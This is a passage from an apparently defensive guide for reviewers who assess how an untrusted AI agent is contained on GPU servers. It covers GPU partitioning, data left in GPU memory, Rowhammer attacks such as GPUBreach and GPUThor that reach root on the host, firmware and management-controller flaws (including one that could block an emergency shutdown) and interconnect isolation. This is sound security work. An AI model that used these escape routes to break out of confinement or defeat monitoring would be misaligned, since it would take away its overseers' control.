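Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) divides a supported data-centre card in hardware into up to seven partitions, each with its own processing units, memory and share of the cache. An operator can assign a partition to a container, which still uses the host's driver, or to a virtual machine by combining MIG with vGPU. MIG leaves the driver shared, though suppliers sometimes describe it as full isolation.

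Many Kubernetes clusters also use time-slicing, in which containers take turns on one GPU. This helps keep an expensive card busy but doesn't partition its memory.

| Method | Host code that confined code can reach | What separates GPU memory | What happens to memory before reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passthrough | Device-assignment code and a little emulation | Each guest has its own card | The operator must clear the card |
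| vGPU | The Virtual GPU Manager and parts of the host driver | A fixed share for each guest | The operator relies on NVIDIA's software to clear the share |
| MIG with containers | The host's GPU driver | Hardware partitions | The operator relies on the driver and firmware |
| MIG with vGPU | The Virtual GPU Manager and parts of the host driver | Hardware partitions | The operator relies on NVIDIA's software |
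| Time-slicing with containers | The host's GPU driver | Page tables for each process | The operator relies on the driver and the card |

MIG has had a few known flaws of its own. CVE-2026-24197, from the May bulletin, concerned an insecure default setting in the code that manages the partitions. Cybersecurity Help explains that a local user could corrupt data or hang the GPU while someone was reconfiguring the partitions, but MITRE's *CVE-2026-24197* (2026) lists denial of service as the only impact. An operator can reduce the exposure by not reconfiguring the partitions while confined code is running.

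### The vGPU manager's record

The vGPU manager had serious flaws before the critical one in September. GCVE (2024), a public vulnerability database, describes a June 2024 flaw in vGPU software that let unprivileged users carry out privileged operations on the host. INCIBE's *CVE-2024-0128* (2024) describes another, from that October, that gave a user in a guest access to "global resources".

GCVE (2025) describes a flaw that let a malicious guest cause a buffer overflow in NVIDIA's Virtual GPU Manager. When the US security agency CISA assessed the flaw in August 2025, it knew of no exploitation but rated the potential technical impact as total. Tenable's *NVIDIA Virtual GPU Manager Multiple Vulnerabilities (October 2025)* describes another memory error that a guest could trigger.

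The September 2026 flaws include an out-of-bounds write that a guest can cause with a specially crafted message. stack.watch's *NVIDIA Virtual GPU Manager* lists that flaw's score as 7.3. The manager also shares some flaws with the ordinary driver. Tenable's *NVIDIA Virtual GPU Manager Multiple Vulnerabilities (May 2026)* includes CVE-2026-24187, which was also the worst flaw in the Linux driver that month.

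Changing the hypervisor doesn't necessarily help. MITRE's *CVE-2026-24200* records a use-after-free error in the vGPU manager on Red Hat's KVM, VMware vSphere, XenServer and Ubuntu. An operator who moved from KVM to VMware to avoid the Linux flaws of 2026 but kept vGPU would still have had this flaw.

Passthrough is therefore the better choice for an untrusted agent that needs a GPU, even though it takes up a whole card. vGPU is easier to justify for guests that trust one another. If cost forces an operator to use vGPU for confined code, the reviewer should treat the vGPU manager as part of the trusted computing base and ask which version is running on the host. The guest's driver is versioned separately, and updating it doesn't update the manager.

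### Data left behind for the next tenant

GPU memory can keep its contents after a program ends, so one tenant can sometimes read another's data without taking over the driver. In *Confidentiality Issues on a GPU in a Virtualized Environment*, Maurice, Neumann and colleagues (2014) tested passthrough by starting one virtual machine after another on the same card. They found that in some configurations the second virtual machine could recover the first one's data. In others, the card's main memory was cleared, but only as a side effect of error correction.

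The study is old, and newer drivers and cards handle memory differently, but its lesson for passthrough still applies. Resetting a card returns it to a known state but may not erase its memory, so the operator must clear the memory separately between tenants. A reviewer can ask for a test in which one guest fills the memory with a known pattern and the next guest, assigned the card in the usual way, looks for that pattern.

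LeftoverLocals, which Sorensen and Khlaaf of the security firm Trail of Bits published in January 2024, describes a flaw involving GPU local memory, a small, fast store that a group of threads uses while working together. Affected GPUs didn't clear local memory between programs, so a new program could read values that an earlier one had left there. In a demonstration on an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, one process reconstructed the answers that a language model was generating for another user. The card leaked about 5.5 megabytes each time a GPU program ran, or about 181 megabytes for each question put to a 7-billion-parameter model.

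The researchers found the flaw (CVE-2023-4969) in GPUs from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination, but not in the NVIDIA cards they tested. Apple fixed it in its M3 and A17 chips, but some older devices stayed vulnerable. Qualcomm released new firmware for some devices, and Imagination fixed its driver software.

AMD chose to address the flaw with a driver mode that it planned to release from March 2024. The mode stops processes from running side by side on the GPU and clears the memory between them. An administrator has to turn it on, so an updated driver alone doesn't show that a shared card is protected. The reviewer should ask to see the setting and, for a newer model, AMD's statement on whether the flaw applies.

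NVIDIA's drivers have had leaks too. NVD's *CVE-2026-24198 Detail* describes a race condition, an error that depends on the timing of two operations, which could expose a limited amount of sensitive memory on Linux. NVIDIA says an "advanced attacker" could trigger it and listed it in the May bulletin. These leaks are most dangerous when an agent shares a GPU with a model whose weights or conversations the operator wants to protect. Giving the agent its own card prevents most of them, as long as someone clears the card before it is used again.

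### AMD, Google and AWS

AMD's Linux driver, amdgpu, is part of the main Linux kernel, and most of the software above it is also open source. Outsiders can therefore follow each change, and often the discussion behind it, which they can't do with NVIDIA's snapshots. AMD has also published the host driver it uses to share some data-centre GPUs among virtual machines. The firmware on both companies' cards is closed.

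Comparing the two companies' flaw counts would be misleading. The Linux kernel's own CVE team assigns identifiers for amdgpu, so many of the driver's flaws never appear in an AMD bulletin. But counting every amdgpu identifier would probably overstate the danger, because the kernel team also assigns them to a wide range of bug fixes, whether or not anyone has shown that an attacker could use the bugs.

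Much less public information is available about Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, which those companies designed for machine learning. Google's cloud customers use TPUs through a closed-source library. AWS distributes the Linux kernel driver for Trainium as source code, which the customer's machine compiles. Neither company publishes regular driver bulletins on the scale of NVIDIA's.

The small number of published flaws in TPU and Trainium software is a sign of little outside scrutiny and almost no evidence about its safety. Anyone can buy an NVIDIA card and attack its driver at home. Most researchers can only rent a TPU or a Trainium chip, and they can't inspect the software on the host. The cloud company can also fix that software without asking customers to install anything, so it has less need to announce a flaw. Google and AWS may test these systems very thoroughly, and a large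 customer can ask for the results.

Without such results, the reviewer should grade the closed parts of both systems as trusted but untested. This matters most when confined code can submit its own programs to the GPU.

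## Checking GPU firmware and GPU memory

The GPU driver relies on the card's closed firmware and memory chips. In 2026, researchers used faults in those chips to gain full control of host machines.

### The processors inside the card

The GPU System Processor (GSP) matters most for containment among the small processors that run an NVIDIA card's firmware. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes it as running trusted firmware to initialise the card, configure it and manage its resources. It has taken over much of the kernel driver's work, so the driver now sends it messages and reads the replies from a queue in the computer's main memory.

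Confined code doesn't normally send messages to the GSP directly. But when the code makes a request to the driver, the driver may pass part of it to the GSP, which exposes the GSP's firmware to input the code has influenced.

Moving the code into the GSP's firmware helps protect the host, because a memory error there damages the card before it can damage the kernel. But auditors can't read it. The firmware normally comes in the driver package, so a reviewer can use the driver version to identify which firmware to ask about.

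### What a signature shows

The card checks firmware before running it. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *FWSEC (Firmware Security)*, cards up to the Ampere generation do this with FWSEC, a program in the card's ROM that verifies the firmware after each reset and then loads it onto the GSP and other processors. Newer cards use a dedicated security processor. It checks a hash and a digital signature and starts the firmware only if both are valid, according to *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* in the same documentation.

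A valid signature shows that NVIDIA released the file and that nobody has changed it since. It doesn't show that the code is correct, because NVIDIA signs every release, including those later found to have flaws. An old, flawed version still has a valid signature, so a reviewer should ask whether the card refuses to load versions older than the current one.

The check also happens only when the firmware loads. If an attacker exploited a flaw in running firmware, the signed file would be unchanged and would pass the check again after a reset.

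### The firmware that NVIDIA writes in SPARK

The best public evidence about the quality of NVIDIA's firmware concerns SPARK, a programming language based on Ada. Programmers write requirements into SPARK code, and software tools then try to prove that the code meets them. The simpler kind of proof shows that the code has no runtime errors, such as writing past the end of a buffer or overflowing a number. A proof of functional correctness, like seL4's, takes much more work.

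AdaCore sells the SPARK tools, and its case study *Adoption of SPARK Ushers in a New Era in Security-Critical Software Development* reports that in late 2018 a small NVIDIA team converted nearly all the code of two C programs to SPARK in three months. One was a root of trust, a program that other security checks depend on. NVIDIA began using SPARK in selected firmware in 2019 and had trained more than 50 developers by the second quarter of 2022. It mostly used SPARK for small, critical pieces of code, and only some of them have proofs of functional correctness.

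| Firmware | What it does | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Image authentication | Checks the GPU's firmware image | NVIDIA uses SPARK |
| Boot ROM | Runs first, and can't change after manufacture | NVIDIA wrote portions in SPARK |
| Secure monitor | Controls access to the most privileged mode | NVIDIA uses SPARK |
| Isolation kernel of an embedded operating system | Keeps programs apart | NVIDIA has formally verified some components |
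| Attestation protocol library | Exchanges signed evidence about the device | AdaCore and NVIDIA wrote it in SPARK for a subset of the standard |
| GSP management firmware | Manages the card's resources | No public proof |

The last row is the important gap. Some of the GSP's code may be in SPARK, since AdaCore mentions "many components" of the GPU firmware image, but AdaCore never names the GSP, so a reviewer can't assume it. NVIDIA's public evidence is strongest for the code that checks whether the firmware may run, and much weaker for the firmware itself, which is a large program.

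The case study doesn't list products or versions, and a company that sells the tools has an interest in a good result. One NVIDIA manager says about 70% of common CVEs can't occur in SPARK, and that auditors needn't read SPARK code to look for misused pointers or overflows. That is reasonable for those errors if the proofs are complete. But SPARK components often run alongside C code, and a proof about one component assumes that the C code calls it correctly. NVIDIA's engineers left runtime checks out of some proved code because they considered them unnecessary, so no check there would catch the problem if the surrounding C code broke an assumption.

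Proving the absence of runtime errors also leaves room for mistakes in logic. CVE-2025-33194 is an example of a logic mistake in firmware. It affects the SROOT firmware of the DGX Spark, a small NVIDIA computer whose name is unrelated to the SPARK language. GCVE (2025) classifies the flaw as checking input before converting it to a standard form, so the software may then use a value that differs from the one it checked. The flaw could disclose information or cause a crash, and CISA knew of no exploitation as of its November 2025 assessment. The record doesn't mention the GSP or the language NVIDIA used.

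NVIDIA rarely describes firmware flaws this specifically. Some of the display-driver flaws in its September 2026 bulletin were in firmware, and the reviewer needs to know which processor each one affected. NVIDIA also has an offensive security team that attacks its products to find flaws, and a large customer can ask whether that team has tested the GSP firmware, which version it tested and what it found. Without an answer, the customer has to rely on firmware that is signed but, as far as the public knows, has been neither proved nor independently audited.

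### Rowhammer on a GPU

Even correct firmware depends on memory that keeps its contents. The main memory of a computer or a GPU stores each bit as an electric charge in a cell, and the cells lie in closely packed rows. If a program accesses one row many thousands of times in quick succession, charge can leak from cells in neighbouring rows until some of their bits flip, an effect called Rowhammer. The program doesn't need permission to use the neighbouring rows, because it never accesses them.

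Researchers have known about Rowhammer in ordinary computer memory for more than a decade. Proofs such as seL4's rely on the assumption that the hardware behaves as modelled, which Rowhammer violates. Memory makers have added defences to their chips, but researchers have repeatedly found ways around them.

*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) reported the first Rowhammer bit flips on an NVIDIA GPU, eight in total on an RTX A6000 workstation card. Flipping a single bit in one of an image-recognition model's weights cut its accuracy from 80% to less than 0.5%. In these tests, the attacker and the victim took turns on the same card, and its error correction was off.

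The damage depended on which bit flipped. Two of the four flips the researchers tried ruined all five models, while the other two made almost no difference. They found no suitable flip for models that store their weights as 32-bit numbers. This kind of corruption doesn't let confined code out of a sandbox, but it could ruin a second model that the operator relies on to monitor the agent if both run on one card.

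### From corrupted data to control of the host

In *GDDRHammer*, Hu, Brown and colleagues tested 17 RTX A6000 cards and eight cards from the newer Ada generation. Bits flipped on 16 of the A6000s and none of the Ada cards, which showed that the one card on which *GPUHammer* had found flips was not unusually weak. The vulnerable cards had between 233 and 4,051 flips per gigabyte, so testing one card is a poor way to predict how many flips another of the same model will have.

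The same paper showed that the flips could expose the host's memory as well as corrupt a model. The GPU's page tables are in the card's own memory, so a flip there can change which memory a program can access. In the demonstration, which ran with error correction off, an ordinary GPU program gained read and write access to all of the host's memory in about a minute.

The attack also needed the host's IOMMU to be off, as did GeForge, a similar attack that other researchers developed in parallel. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) quotes a report that the IOMMU is off in default BIOS settings. An operator who has never checked the setting may therefore be running without it.

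GPUBreach, an attack that became public in April 2026, worked while the IOMMU was enabled. Lin and colleagues used an RTX A6000 without error correction. Their program first gained access to all of the card's memory, which let it steal another program's cryptographic keys and read a language model's weights. It then gained root on the host.

### What the IOMMU leaves to the driver

During GPUBreach, the IOMMU kept the card's writes within the permitted memory. That included memory shared with the driver, which the driver and the card need to exchange messages. But NVIDIA's driver trusted what it read there, including messages that were supposed to come from the GSP, and used some values without checking that they were in range. False values led to memory errors in the host's kernel.

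The IOMMU limits where a device may write, but it doesn't affect whether the driver trusts the data it then reads. A containment claim based on the IOMMU therefore also needs evidence of how the driver checks data from the card. Firmware signatures can't provide that evidence, because the attackers could send the driver false data without altering the signed firmware.

The driver's part of the problem extends beyond the RTX A6000. Lin and colleagues also tested it on a laptop RTX 3080 and an L4 server card, using simulated bit flips because they had seen no real ones on either card. They confirmed that it affected driver versions from 545.23.08 to 580.95.05. Better memory would make the driver's mistakes harder to exploit but wouldn't correct them.

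The researchers also found that some range checks in the driver's source code are for debugging only, and NVIDIA's release builds leave them out. An auditor who reads the published source without examining how NVIDIA builds it could wrongly conclude that the released driver performs these checks.

The paper recommends that the driver treat all data from the GPU as untrusted and check it before use. The researchers told NVIDIA about the attack on 11 November 2025, and the company replied that it might update its Rowhammer notice. The paper doesn't name a driver version that adds the missing checks, so the operator should ask NVIDIA which version, if any, does.

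The consequences also depend on where the driver runs. The researchers mainly studied cards attached directly to the host, including those that containers share. In arrangement A with containers, confined code that took over the driver would control the host. With passthrough, the same mistakes would probably give an attacker control of only the guest kernel, provided the IOMMU confined the card to that guest's memory.

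### GPUThor and error correction

After GPUHammer, NVIDIA's main advice was to turn on error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra bits alongside the data. The version on these workstation cards can correct one wrong bit in each 16 bytes and detect two. If three bits are wrong, it may change a fourth and report the error as fixed. ECC was still enough to stop the earlier attacks, because they flipped too few bits for several to fall within the same 16 bytes.

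*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports between about 72,000 and 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte with ECC off on four workstation cards, the RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000, compared with the 16 per gigabyte reported in *GPUHammer*. On the A6000, the time needed to take over the host with ECC off fell from almost 22 hours to about one minute.

The researchers could test ECC only on the A6000, because the cloud provider that rented them the other three cards didn't let customers enable it. They recorded 94 errors that ECC detected but couldn't correct, and one that it mishandled without reporting an error. They searched only four memory banks, about half a gigabyte of the card's 48, so a full search would probably find more.

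The researchers used the silent error to gain root on the host with both ECC and the IOMMU on. Another 26 errors that ECC had detected were suitable too, because the card lets programs continue for about 10 milliseconds after it detects an error. That was long enough to gain root if the IOMMU was off. Detecting an error is therefore not enough if the card doesn't stop programs immediately.

Preparing the attack took about four days, which gives an operator some chance of noticing it. The card counts the errors it corrects, and a sudden rise is a warning sign if someone is monitoring the count. But the counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors, and the card's record of retired memory rows doesn't include silent errors.

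GPUThor can also do damage without reaching the host. On these cards, each uncorrectable error stops every program until someone resets the card. GPUThor caused about one such error an hour on the A6000, and within 18 hours the card reported that it was eligible for replacement.

| Attack | Cards with real bit flips | ECC | IOMMU | Most serious result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | One RTX A6000 | Off | Not relevant | Ruined a model's accuracy |
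| GDDRHammer | 16 of 17 RTX A6000s | Off | Off | Access to all host memory |
| GPUBreach | RTX A6000 | Off | On | Root on the host |
| GPUThor | RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000 | On, for the A6000 only | On | Root on the host |

Some news reports overstated GPUThor's results. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026) states that GPUThor gave root access on all four cards with ECC enabled, but the paper shows this only for the A6000. The article also gives 15 November 2026 as the planned release date for the attack code. Operators should now assume that attackers have the code and no longer need the researchers' expertise.

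### What the tests say about data-centre GPUs

All the cards that showed real bit flips in these papers are Ampere workstation cards with GDDR6 memory. The large GPUs that train and serve most frontier models use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips beside the processor. Researchers have tested HBM much less.

*GPUHammer* reports no bit flips on an A100, which has HBM2e, and *GPUThor* reports none on an A30, which has HBM2. Neither paper reports testing the HBM3 memory in newer cards such as the H100. Lin and colleagues also found no flips on several cards with other kinds of GDDR memory or newer designs, including the A10, L4 and L40, which cloud companies often use to run models.

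These results are encouraging, but they don't show that HBM is immune. The researchers had developed their methods on GDDR6, and HBM may need different ones. According to *GPUHammer*, the A100's memory chips also have built-in error correction, which could hide single flips. Hidden flips would be harmless by themselves, but if the tests can't detect them, the memory's margin of safety remains unknown.

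The Next Web suggests that GPUThor's path to root might work on the A100. This is based on the paper's argument that ECC of this strength can't reliably handle three wrong bits on any card. Nobody has shown that an attacker can cause three bit flips of this kind on an A100. The A100 and later server cards can also confine a detected error to the program that triggered it, so one error doesn't have to stop other users' work.

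It is also unclear how much hardware partitioning (MIG) helps. *GPUHammer* argues that MIG would prevent the cross-tenant data corruption it demonstrated, because MIG keeps tenants in separate memory banks. Lin and colleagues list GPUBreach's effect under MIG as unknown. GPUBreach was designed to change the attacker's own page tables, so separating tenants' data may not be enough.

### NVIDIA's advice

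In July 2025, NVIDIA pointed out in a notice that ECC had stopped GPUHammer, according to The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026). TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* lists workstation and data-centre cards from Volta to Blackwell among the products for which NVIDIA recommended ECC. That was good advice against the attack known at the time.

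NVIDIA issued a new notice on 21 August 2026. According to OSG (2026), it advises combining ECC with IOMMU isolation, monitoring memory errors and reviewing who shares each GPU. NVIDIA recommends its data-centre products for higher assurance, and says that a properly configured IOMMU can "block or substantially limit" the demonstrated route to the host. "Substantially limit" fits the evidence better, because the IOMMU blocked the attack that used detected errors but the one silent error was enough to get past it.

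NVIDIA hasn't assigned GPUThor a CVE, so a vulnerability scanner may give no warning even for a card that researchers have shown to be vulnerable. A driver update alone can't fully fix a weakness in the memory chips. Lin and colleagues recommend stronger error correction and better defences inside the memory, which mostly means new hardware.

ECC is still worth turning on because it makes an attack slower and more visible, even though it uses about 6% of the memory on these cards and can slow programs by up to 10%. Many operators leave it off, and GPUBreach found two cloud companies that disabled it by default on workstation cards. A reviewer should ask for the ECC status of the actual card, especially if it is rented, and for evidence from the host that the IOMMU is enforcing its limits.

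In arrangement A, the exact card model also matters. An Ampere workstation card with GDDR6 is a poor choice if confined code has to run its own GPU programs, and sharing one through containers is worse. In arrangement B, the confined code can't use any of these four attacks directly, because each requires the attacker to run their own program on the GPU.

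## Checking server firmware, management controllers and interconnects

An operator who has chosen a suitable GPU and turned on its error correction still relies on the server around it and the links to other servers. A virtual machine can't observe most of this equipment, and confined code usually can't send it anything directly. To exploit most of its known flaws, an attacker therefore first needs other access, such as administrator rights on the host or a connection to the management network. Some ordinary set-ups give confined code that access, so the reviewer has to check for it.

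### Start-up firmware

When a server powers on, its processor first runs firmware from a flash chip on the motherboard. On most servers this firmware follows a standard called UEFI, though many people still call it the BIOS. The firmware prepares the memory and devices, then loads the operating system. If an attacker changed the firmware, reinstalling the operating system wouldn't remove the changes, because the firmware isn't on the disk.

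On Intel and AMD processors, part of the firmware stays in memory after start-up and runs in System Management Mode, which has more privilege than the hypervisor. In August 2024 the security firm IOActive published Sinkclose (CVE-2023-31315), a flaw that let software get into this mode on many AMD processors. An attacker needed control of the host's kernel to exploit it, so controlling a guest's kernel wasn't enough.

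Data centres often start servers over a network, which exposes the firmware to other machines. In January 2024 the security firm Quarkslab published PixieFail, a set of nine flaws in the networking code of EDK II, an open-source version of UEFI that many suppliers build on. To exploit them, an attacker needed access to the network that the servers start from. Confined code doesn't need access to that network, and the operator can test that it has none.

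Fixes at this level arrive slowly. A correction to EDK II usually goes to a firmware company, then to the server's maker, which adapts it to each motherboard, and finally to the operator, who has to restart the server. The reviewer should compare the installed firmware version with the server maker's latest release, since the operating system's package list won't show it.

### Processor microcode

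Microcode is a layer of instructions inside the processor that controls how it carries out some program instructions. Manufacturers fix processor faults with signed microcode updates, which the firmware or operating system loads each time the server starts.

In February 2025 AMD disclosed that some of its processors didn't properly check the signatures on microcode updates. An attacker with local administrator rights could use the flaw, CVE-2024-56161, to load malicious microcode, according to AMD's description as reproduced by GCVE (2025). Five Google researchers found the flaw and demonstrated it with an update that made the processor's random-number instruction always return 4.

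Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026) groups this flaw with a related one, CVE-2024-36347, and lists AMD's Zen 1 to Zen 5 processors as affected. An operating-system update can't fully fix the problem, so the operator needs new start-up firmware from the server's maker. A Linux support contract adds little assurance, because Red Hat says in its entry for *CVE-2024-56161* that it has "very limited to no visibility and control" over binary files from other suppliers and in most cases simply passes them on.

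The flaw doesn't directly let code escape a virtual machine, because hypervisors don't let a guest load microcode into the real processor. It matters more if the operator gives confined code a whole physical server with administrator rights. It also undermines AMD's SEV-SNP memory protection, and altered microcode could violate the assumption in proofs such as seL4's that the hardware behaves as specified.

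### The AMI MegaRAC flaw

The baseboard management controller (BMC) has its own firmware, operating system and network address, as TechSpot's *Thousands of server motherboards are vulnerable to controller flaws* (2026) explains. It works even when the server is off, as long as the power supply is connected. Administrators can reinstall the server through the BMC, so anyone who controls it can replace the host's software without finding a flaw in the host's kernel.

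AMI's MegaRAC is controller software that many server makers use. In March 2025 Eclypsium, a firmware security company, disclosed CVE-2024-54085, a flaw that let an attacker bypass MegaRAC's login. The Stack lists Asus, ASRock, Gigabyte, HPE and Lenovo among the makers with affected servers. The Hacker News reports a CVSS version 4 score of 10.0 for the flaw. An attacker could use it to control the server remotely, alter firmware or permanently damage motherboard components.

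An attacker could reach the flaw over the network or from the host. A separate management network would have blocked only the network route. Many servers also have an internal link that lets software on the host query the management controller. Virtual machines don't normally have access to this link, but code running directly on the host might, so the reviewer should ask whether the link is on and which processes can use it.

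On 25 June 2025 the US agency CISA added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited. NIST's *CVE-2024-54085* lists 16 July as the deadline for federal agencies to deal with it. According to Eclypsium's *A Historic First*, it was the first management-controller flaw on the list. CISA's alert cites evidence of exploitation but doesn't describe the attacks, so operators can't judge from it how common they were.

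### Controller flaws in 2026

At the DEF CON conference in August 2026, HD Moore of the security company runZero presented 123 confirmed vulnerabilities in management equipment from eight suppliers. *Out of band, out of mind* (Kerner, 2026) describes them as largely unpatched. runZero names products from Supermicro, HPE, Dell, AMI, Raritan, H3C and Fujitsu, and the open-source OpenBMC, but is withholding details of individual flaws until it has finished disclosing them to the suppliers.

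Changing supplier is therefore unlikely to solve the problem. The makers of these controllers also fixed several flaws that they have described individually.

| Flaw | Product | Access needed | Most serious effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-20093 | Cisco server controllers | Network connection, no login | Administrator access to the controller |
| CVE-2026-20094, -20095 and -20096 | Cisco server controllers | Network connection and a login | Root on the controller |
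| Command injection, June 2026 | Supermicro controllers | Administrator login to the controller | Permanent compromise of the controller |
| CVE-2026-7868 | OpenBMC on IBM servers | Read-only login | Administrator access to the controller |
| CVE-2026-18849 | OpenBMC on IBM servers | Administrator login to the controller | Code execution on the controller |

The first Cisco flaw is the most serious because an attacker doesn't need an account to exploit it. *Critical authentication vulnerability discovered in Cisco Server Management module* reports that the flaw is in the function for changing passwords. For the other three, Cisco has released updates and says there is no workaround, so an operator who can't install the update has to restrict access to the controller.

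IBM's *This Power System update is being released to address CVE-2026-7868* gives that flaw a score of only 6.5, although it turns a read-only user into an administrator. The score includes the change in the user's rights as harm to integrity, but not what an administrator could do next. Operators often give read-only accounts to monitoring tools, and the password may be in a configuration file that many people can read. The second IBM flaw is in the controller's firmware update process, and Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-18849* (2026) advises operators to install images only from trusted sources.

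A flaw that lets an attacker change the controller's firmware matters even if it requires an administrator login, which already gives control of the server. The attacker's code can stay in the firmware after someone changes the password and reinstalls the server.

In 2025, the security firm Binarly found two ways to bypass Supermicro's firmware checks that would let an attacker permanently install an altered image. heise online's *Attackers can embed backdoors on servers with Supermicro boards* reports that one of them was possible because an earlier fix was incomplete. The first fix for the NVIDIA Container Toolkit was also incomplete.

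Supermicro's *Vulnerability Disclosure* credits the red team at CoreWeave, a company that rents out GPU servers, with finding the June 2026 flaw. *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure*, from NVIDIA's offensive security team, reports 18 vulnerabilities in the firmware the team analysed and working exploits for nine. Large operators can evidently test this layer themselves, so a reviewer can reasonably ask them for their results.

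A GPU server may have more than one management controller. NVIDIA's HGX boards, which hold the GPUs, have an HGX Management Controller in addition to the server's own BMC. GCVE (2025) describes CVE-2025-23337, which let a BMC administrator gain administrator access to the HGX controller on GB200, GB300 and B300 systems. An inventory that lists one controller per server may omit the one on the GPU board.

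### Who can reach the controllers

Operators should keep controllers on a private network, but many don't. The Hacker News' *24,650 Internet-Exposed BMCs Disclose IPMI Password Hashes Before Login* (2026) reports that the security company Lava found 36,872 controllers that answered requests from the public internet over IPMI, an old management protocol. Of these, 24,650 gave out a scrambled form of a password before login, so an attacker could try to guess the password offline. The weakness (CVE-2013-4786) is in the protocol, so updating the firmware doesn't remove it. Operators have to turn off IPMI over the network or make the password too long to guess.

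Other scans give different totals. Kerner reports about 51,000 devices, while TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers* reports 86,000 exposed controllers of all kinds and another 120,000 inside company networks. Internal controllers matter more for containment, because confined code starts inside the operator's network. Moore's team found them in worse condition than those on the internet. Some gave access to servers with a million dollars' worth of GPUs through a web page with no password.

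Exposure can also happen by accident. On many servers, the host and the controller share a network port. If the controller loses its settings, it may request a new address on whatever network the port is connected to, which could be the one the confined code uses. A reviewer who checks the network plan but not the live network would miss this.

Provisioning software can also expose a server's management controller. OpenStack's Ironic installs operating systems on physical servers by sending commands to their controllers. OpenStack's *OSSA-2026-025* (2026) describes a flaw (CVE-2026-54423) that let a user with permission to deploy a server send commands meant only for system administrators to that server's controller. An agent that manages infrastructure might have that permission. Ironic versions 29.0.6, 32.0.2, 35.0.2 and 37.0.1 fix the flaw.

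Renting out whole physical servers creates a further problem, because each customer has administrator rights on the host. In 2019 Eclypsium rented such a server from IBM's cloud and made a harmless change to the controller's firmware. The change was still there after IBM took the server back and prepared it for another customer. After an agent has used a physical server, the operator should therefore reinstall all the firmware as well as wipe the disks.

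Emergency shutdowns often depend on these controllers too. The BMC usually carries out the command to switch off a server remotely, so an attacker who controlled it could block the shutdown. A networked power strip is an alternative, but runZero's list of affected products includes Raritan power equipment. The containment plan should name someone who can get to the room and disconnect the power by hand.

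### PCIe inside the server

The IOMMU separates tenants on PCI Express (PCIe), the link between the processor and its devices. But GPUs and network cards often share a PCIe switch, which can pass data directly between them without going through the IOMMU. A feature called Access Control Services can make the switch send this traffic to the processor first. Some operators turn it off because direct transfers are faster, which is reasonable on a server with one tenant but risky on a shared one.

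PCIe traffic is unencrypted unless the hardware supports an addition called Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) and the operator turns it on. In December 2025 PCI-SIG, the body that maintains the standard, disclosed three flaws in IDE that could make a device accept outdated or incorrect data. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates vulnerability disclosure, describes them in *Vulnerabilities identified in PCIe Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) protocol specification* (2025). One flaw (CVE-2025-9612) is a missing integrity check that allows traffic to arrive in the wrong order. The other two (CVE-2025-9613 and CVE-2025-9614) arise when a device doesn't fully clear old state.

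An attacker would need physical or low-level access to the link, which code in a virtual machine doesn't have. AMD's *PCIe Specification Issues* gives the first flaw a score of just 1.8. These flaws matter mainly to operators who use IDE to protect data from someone with access to the hardware.

Because the mistakes were in the standard, a company could have followed it and still built a flawed product. AMD and Intel confirmed that they had affected products, while NVIDIA, Dell and two others said they had none. CERT/CC listed the status of the other 19 organisations, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, as unknown. The fix is a correction to the standard, which manufacturers have to implement in new firmware or hardware. CERT/CC warns that operating systems may not detect the problem, so a software scan can't confirm that a server is safe.

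### NVLink and its switches

NVLink lets one NVIDIA GPU read and write another's memory much faster than it could over PCIe. It may connect eight GPUs inside a server, and in a rack-sized system such as the GB300 NVL72 it connects 72 GPUs across many servers. This traffic goes through NVIDIA's switches and never passes through a host's IOMMU, so even a correctly configured IOMMU doesn't separate tenants on NVLink.

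NVIDIA's Fabric Manager software provides the separation instead, by dividing the GPUs into partitions and programming the switches to carry traffic only within each partition. The operator has to trust this software, the switches' firmware and whoever assigns the partitions. NVLink traffic is normally unencrypted, but NVIDIA introduced encryption for it with the Blackwell generation, as part of its confidential-computing features.

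The switches in rack-sized systems run an operating system called NVOS. AhnLab's *NVIDIA (Triton Inference Server) Product Security Update Recommendation for August 2026* (2026) lists NVOS for the GB300 and for InfiniBand switches among the affected products. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security says that versions before 25.0.2.4438 and 25.0.2.6077 are affected. An operator who updates only the servers would miss these fixes.

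Independent research on NVLink is scarce. A team including researchers from the University of California, Riverside, showed in 2022 that a program on one GPU could learn about activity on another by timing memory accesses over NVLink, and that cooperating programs could use the same effect to exchange messages. The GPUs in that work could already communicate. There appears to be no published attempt to break the partitions on a rack-sized system, and no published proof or independent audit of Fabric Manager. The reviewer should treat NVLink partitions as trusted but untested unless NVIDIA or the operator can provide test results.

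### InfiniBand and Ethernet

Large training jobs need thousands of GPUs to exchange data, so their servers use remote direct memory access (RDMA), which lets a network card read or write another server's memory without involving that server's processor. A program registers a region of its memory with the card and receives a numerical key, which a remote program must present to use the region. The host's kernel helps set up the connection but doesn't inspect the transfers.

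On InfiniBand networks, a program called the subnet manager assigns servers to partitions. Each packet carries a partition key, and network cards reject packets from other partitions. Switches can enforce the partitions too, if the operator configures them to. This is safer because an attacker who took over a server might also gain control of its network card. A reviewer should therefore ask for the switch configuration as well as the list of partitions.

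InfiniBand traffic is normally unencrypted, including the keys that control access. Researchers at ETH Zurich showed in 2021 that some RDMA products also generated memory keys that an attacker could predict. An application can encrypt its own data, but this takes processor time and reduces the benefit of RDMA.

Ethernet can also carry RDMA traffic. The operator usually separates tenants with virtual networks, which switches or network cards enforce. The same kind of key protects each memory region. Encryption is optional. MACsec encrypts one link at a time, so each switch along the route can still read the data, while IPsec can encrypt it all the way from one server to another.

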